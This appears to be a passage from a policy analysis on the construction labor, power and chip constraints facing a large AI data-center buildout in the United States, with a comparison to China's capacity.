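In a September survey by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the share of builders reporting labor shortages averaged 47 percent across nine trades, up from 42 percent in April 2025. That is higher than at any time in the 2004 to 2006 boom, when builders started more than 1.8 million homes a year, compared with about 1.36 million in 2025. An NAHB economist said data centers were among the competitors for labor.

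Ken Simonson, the chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, doubts that data centers alone explain the slump in homebuilding. He attributes most of it to high mortgage rates and house prices that have risen faster than incomes. He is probably right about the number of homes, since builders start fewer houses when fewer people can afford them. Weak demand would also hold down residential pay, so the pay gap fits his explanation as well as it fits KPMG's.

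Weak demand does not easily explain more complaints of shortages, since builders who start fewer houses should find crews more easily. The supply of workers is also shrinking. Data centers are one possible cause, and immigration enforcement is another, because housing relies more heavily on immigrants than data centers do. KPMG found that when enforcement shrank the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013, affected counties built fewer homes, and the prices of comparable new homes rose 12 to 17 percent within three years.

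A ten-gigawatt program would add to this pressure but would not cause a housing crisis. The NAHB has estimated that an average single-family house supports about 2.9 full-time jobs for a year, including jobs at suppliers and in offices. On-site labor is only part of that, so the program's 108,500 person-years would equal the labor in at least 37,000 houses and perhaps twice as many. Builders start about 2.7 million homes in two years, so the program would displace 1 to 3 percent of them even if every worker came from housing. A 100 GW program would displace ten times as many, or up to a quarter of two years' starts, mostly in the states where the campuses were being built.

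### If the boom ends first

Investors may cut funding for private AI projects, freeing workers before the government program needs them. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

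Share prices affect who can borrow to pay electricians. A slump would hurt developers that need outside money, such as SB Energy with its unfunded gas plants in Ohio, before it hurt Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI found that AI spending was already using most of the big companies' operating profits, so they also have less spare profit to draw on in a slump than they once had. If their AI spending fell by a quarter, orders would drop by about $250 billion a year, nearly as much as the ten-gigawatt program would spend.

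Cancelled projects would free workers slowly. A campus with its roof on needs electricians for another year or so, even if the owner's share price falls, so cancellations in early 2027 would not leave electricians idle until 2028. That would suit a program that started in January 2027, because its own halls would reach fit-out at about that time. There is no sign yet that contractors are releasing workers. Non-residential contractors were still well ahead on the year in November, though a yearly total could hide a recent downturn.

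The government would have to act within a year or two of the downturn, before too many construction workers left the industry. American construction employment fell from about 7.7 million in 2006 to about 5.5 million in 2011, and many of those who left never came back. Contractors also stopped taking apprentices, and a decade later the industry was still complaining about the lack of workers who would have trained in those years.

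A state program would come closest to adding capacity during a slump in AI investment. It could hire idle crews, take over places in the turbine queue, and buy half-built campuses at a discount, as Microsoft did on a small scale when it took up the expansion that OpenAI dropped at Abilene. The country would end up with about as much compute as the boom would have produced, but at public expense. Congress would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology just after investors had decided it was worth less, though a confrontation with China might persuade it to do so.

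### The same questions for China

China has the spare builders that the United States lacks. Its construction industry employs about 50 million people, roughly six times as many as the American one, and the program's 100,000 workers would be 0.2 percent of them. Housebuilding has collapsed since 2021, and in 2024 developers started less than 40 percent as much floor space as at the peak. The workforce is aging, and crews who pour concrete for apartment blocks can't commission switchgear, but China's power and railway builders have been busy for two decades.

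Housing Chinese construction workers would take little planning because they usually live, and expect to live, several to a room in prefabricated dormitories on or beside the site. They do so for pay that would not persuade an American electrician to leave home.

Power is the largest difference. China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, against roughly 50 GW in the United States. Most of it was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than they would at full capacity, but about 54 GW was thermal, mainly coal. The ten-gigawatt example would use less than a fifth of one year's thermal additions. China also makes more than half the world's steel and has more than half the world's capacity to make transformers, so its builders don't face the same waits as American builders. Because they can use coal plants, they also avoid most of the wait for gas turbines.

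The Chinese state directs labor mostly through the companies it owns. In early 2020 a state-owned construction company built the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, with more than 7,000 workers and factory-made rooms. Officials gave the order, and the company recruited crews through its subcontractors, largely by paying well above the normal rate. Workers can normally change employers freely, and migrant workers often do. In an emergency the state could go further than Washington can. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets it call up men aged 18 to 60 and women 18 to 55 for defense service once the country has declared a mobilization. Independent unions are illegal, so the state would not have to negotiate with them over which trade may pull cable.

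None of this supplies chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In Epoch AI's survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had about 15 percent. If China had the same share of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, it would have about 3 million, a sixth of the number needed in the ten-gigawatt example.

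Domestic production could not close that gap in two years. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, and output has presumably grown since. But even if Huawei made a million a year, each with about 80 percent of an H100's computing power, filling the example's halls would take more than 20 years.

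China can make up for weak chips, up to a point, with its construction workforce and power stations. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its processors and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, does about 1.7 times the computing of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip rack while drawing nearly four times the electricity. At that ratio, China would need about 23 GW to match 10 GW of Nvidia machines. It could probably build that much, but it would also need more than twice as many processors per unit of computing, and it is short of both processors and the memory they use.

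Chinese local governments have already built more AI data centers than they had good uses for. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that many of those built in the rush after ChatGPT stood largely unused because inexperienced developers had put them in the wrong places or equipped them for work that customers no longer wanted.
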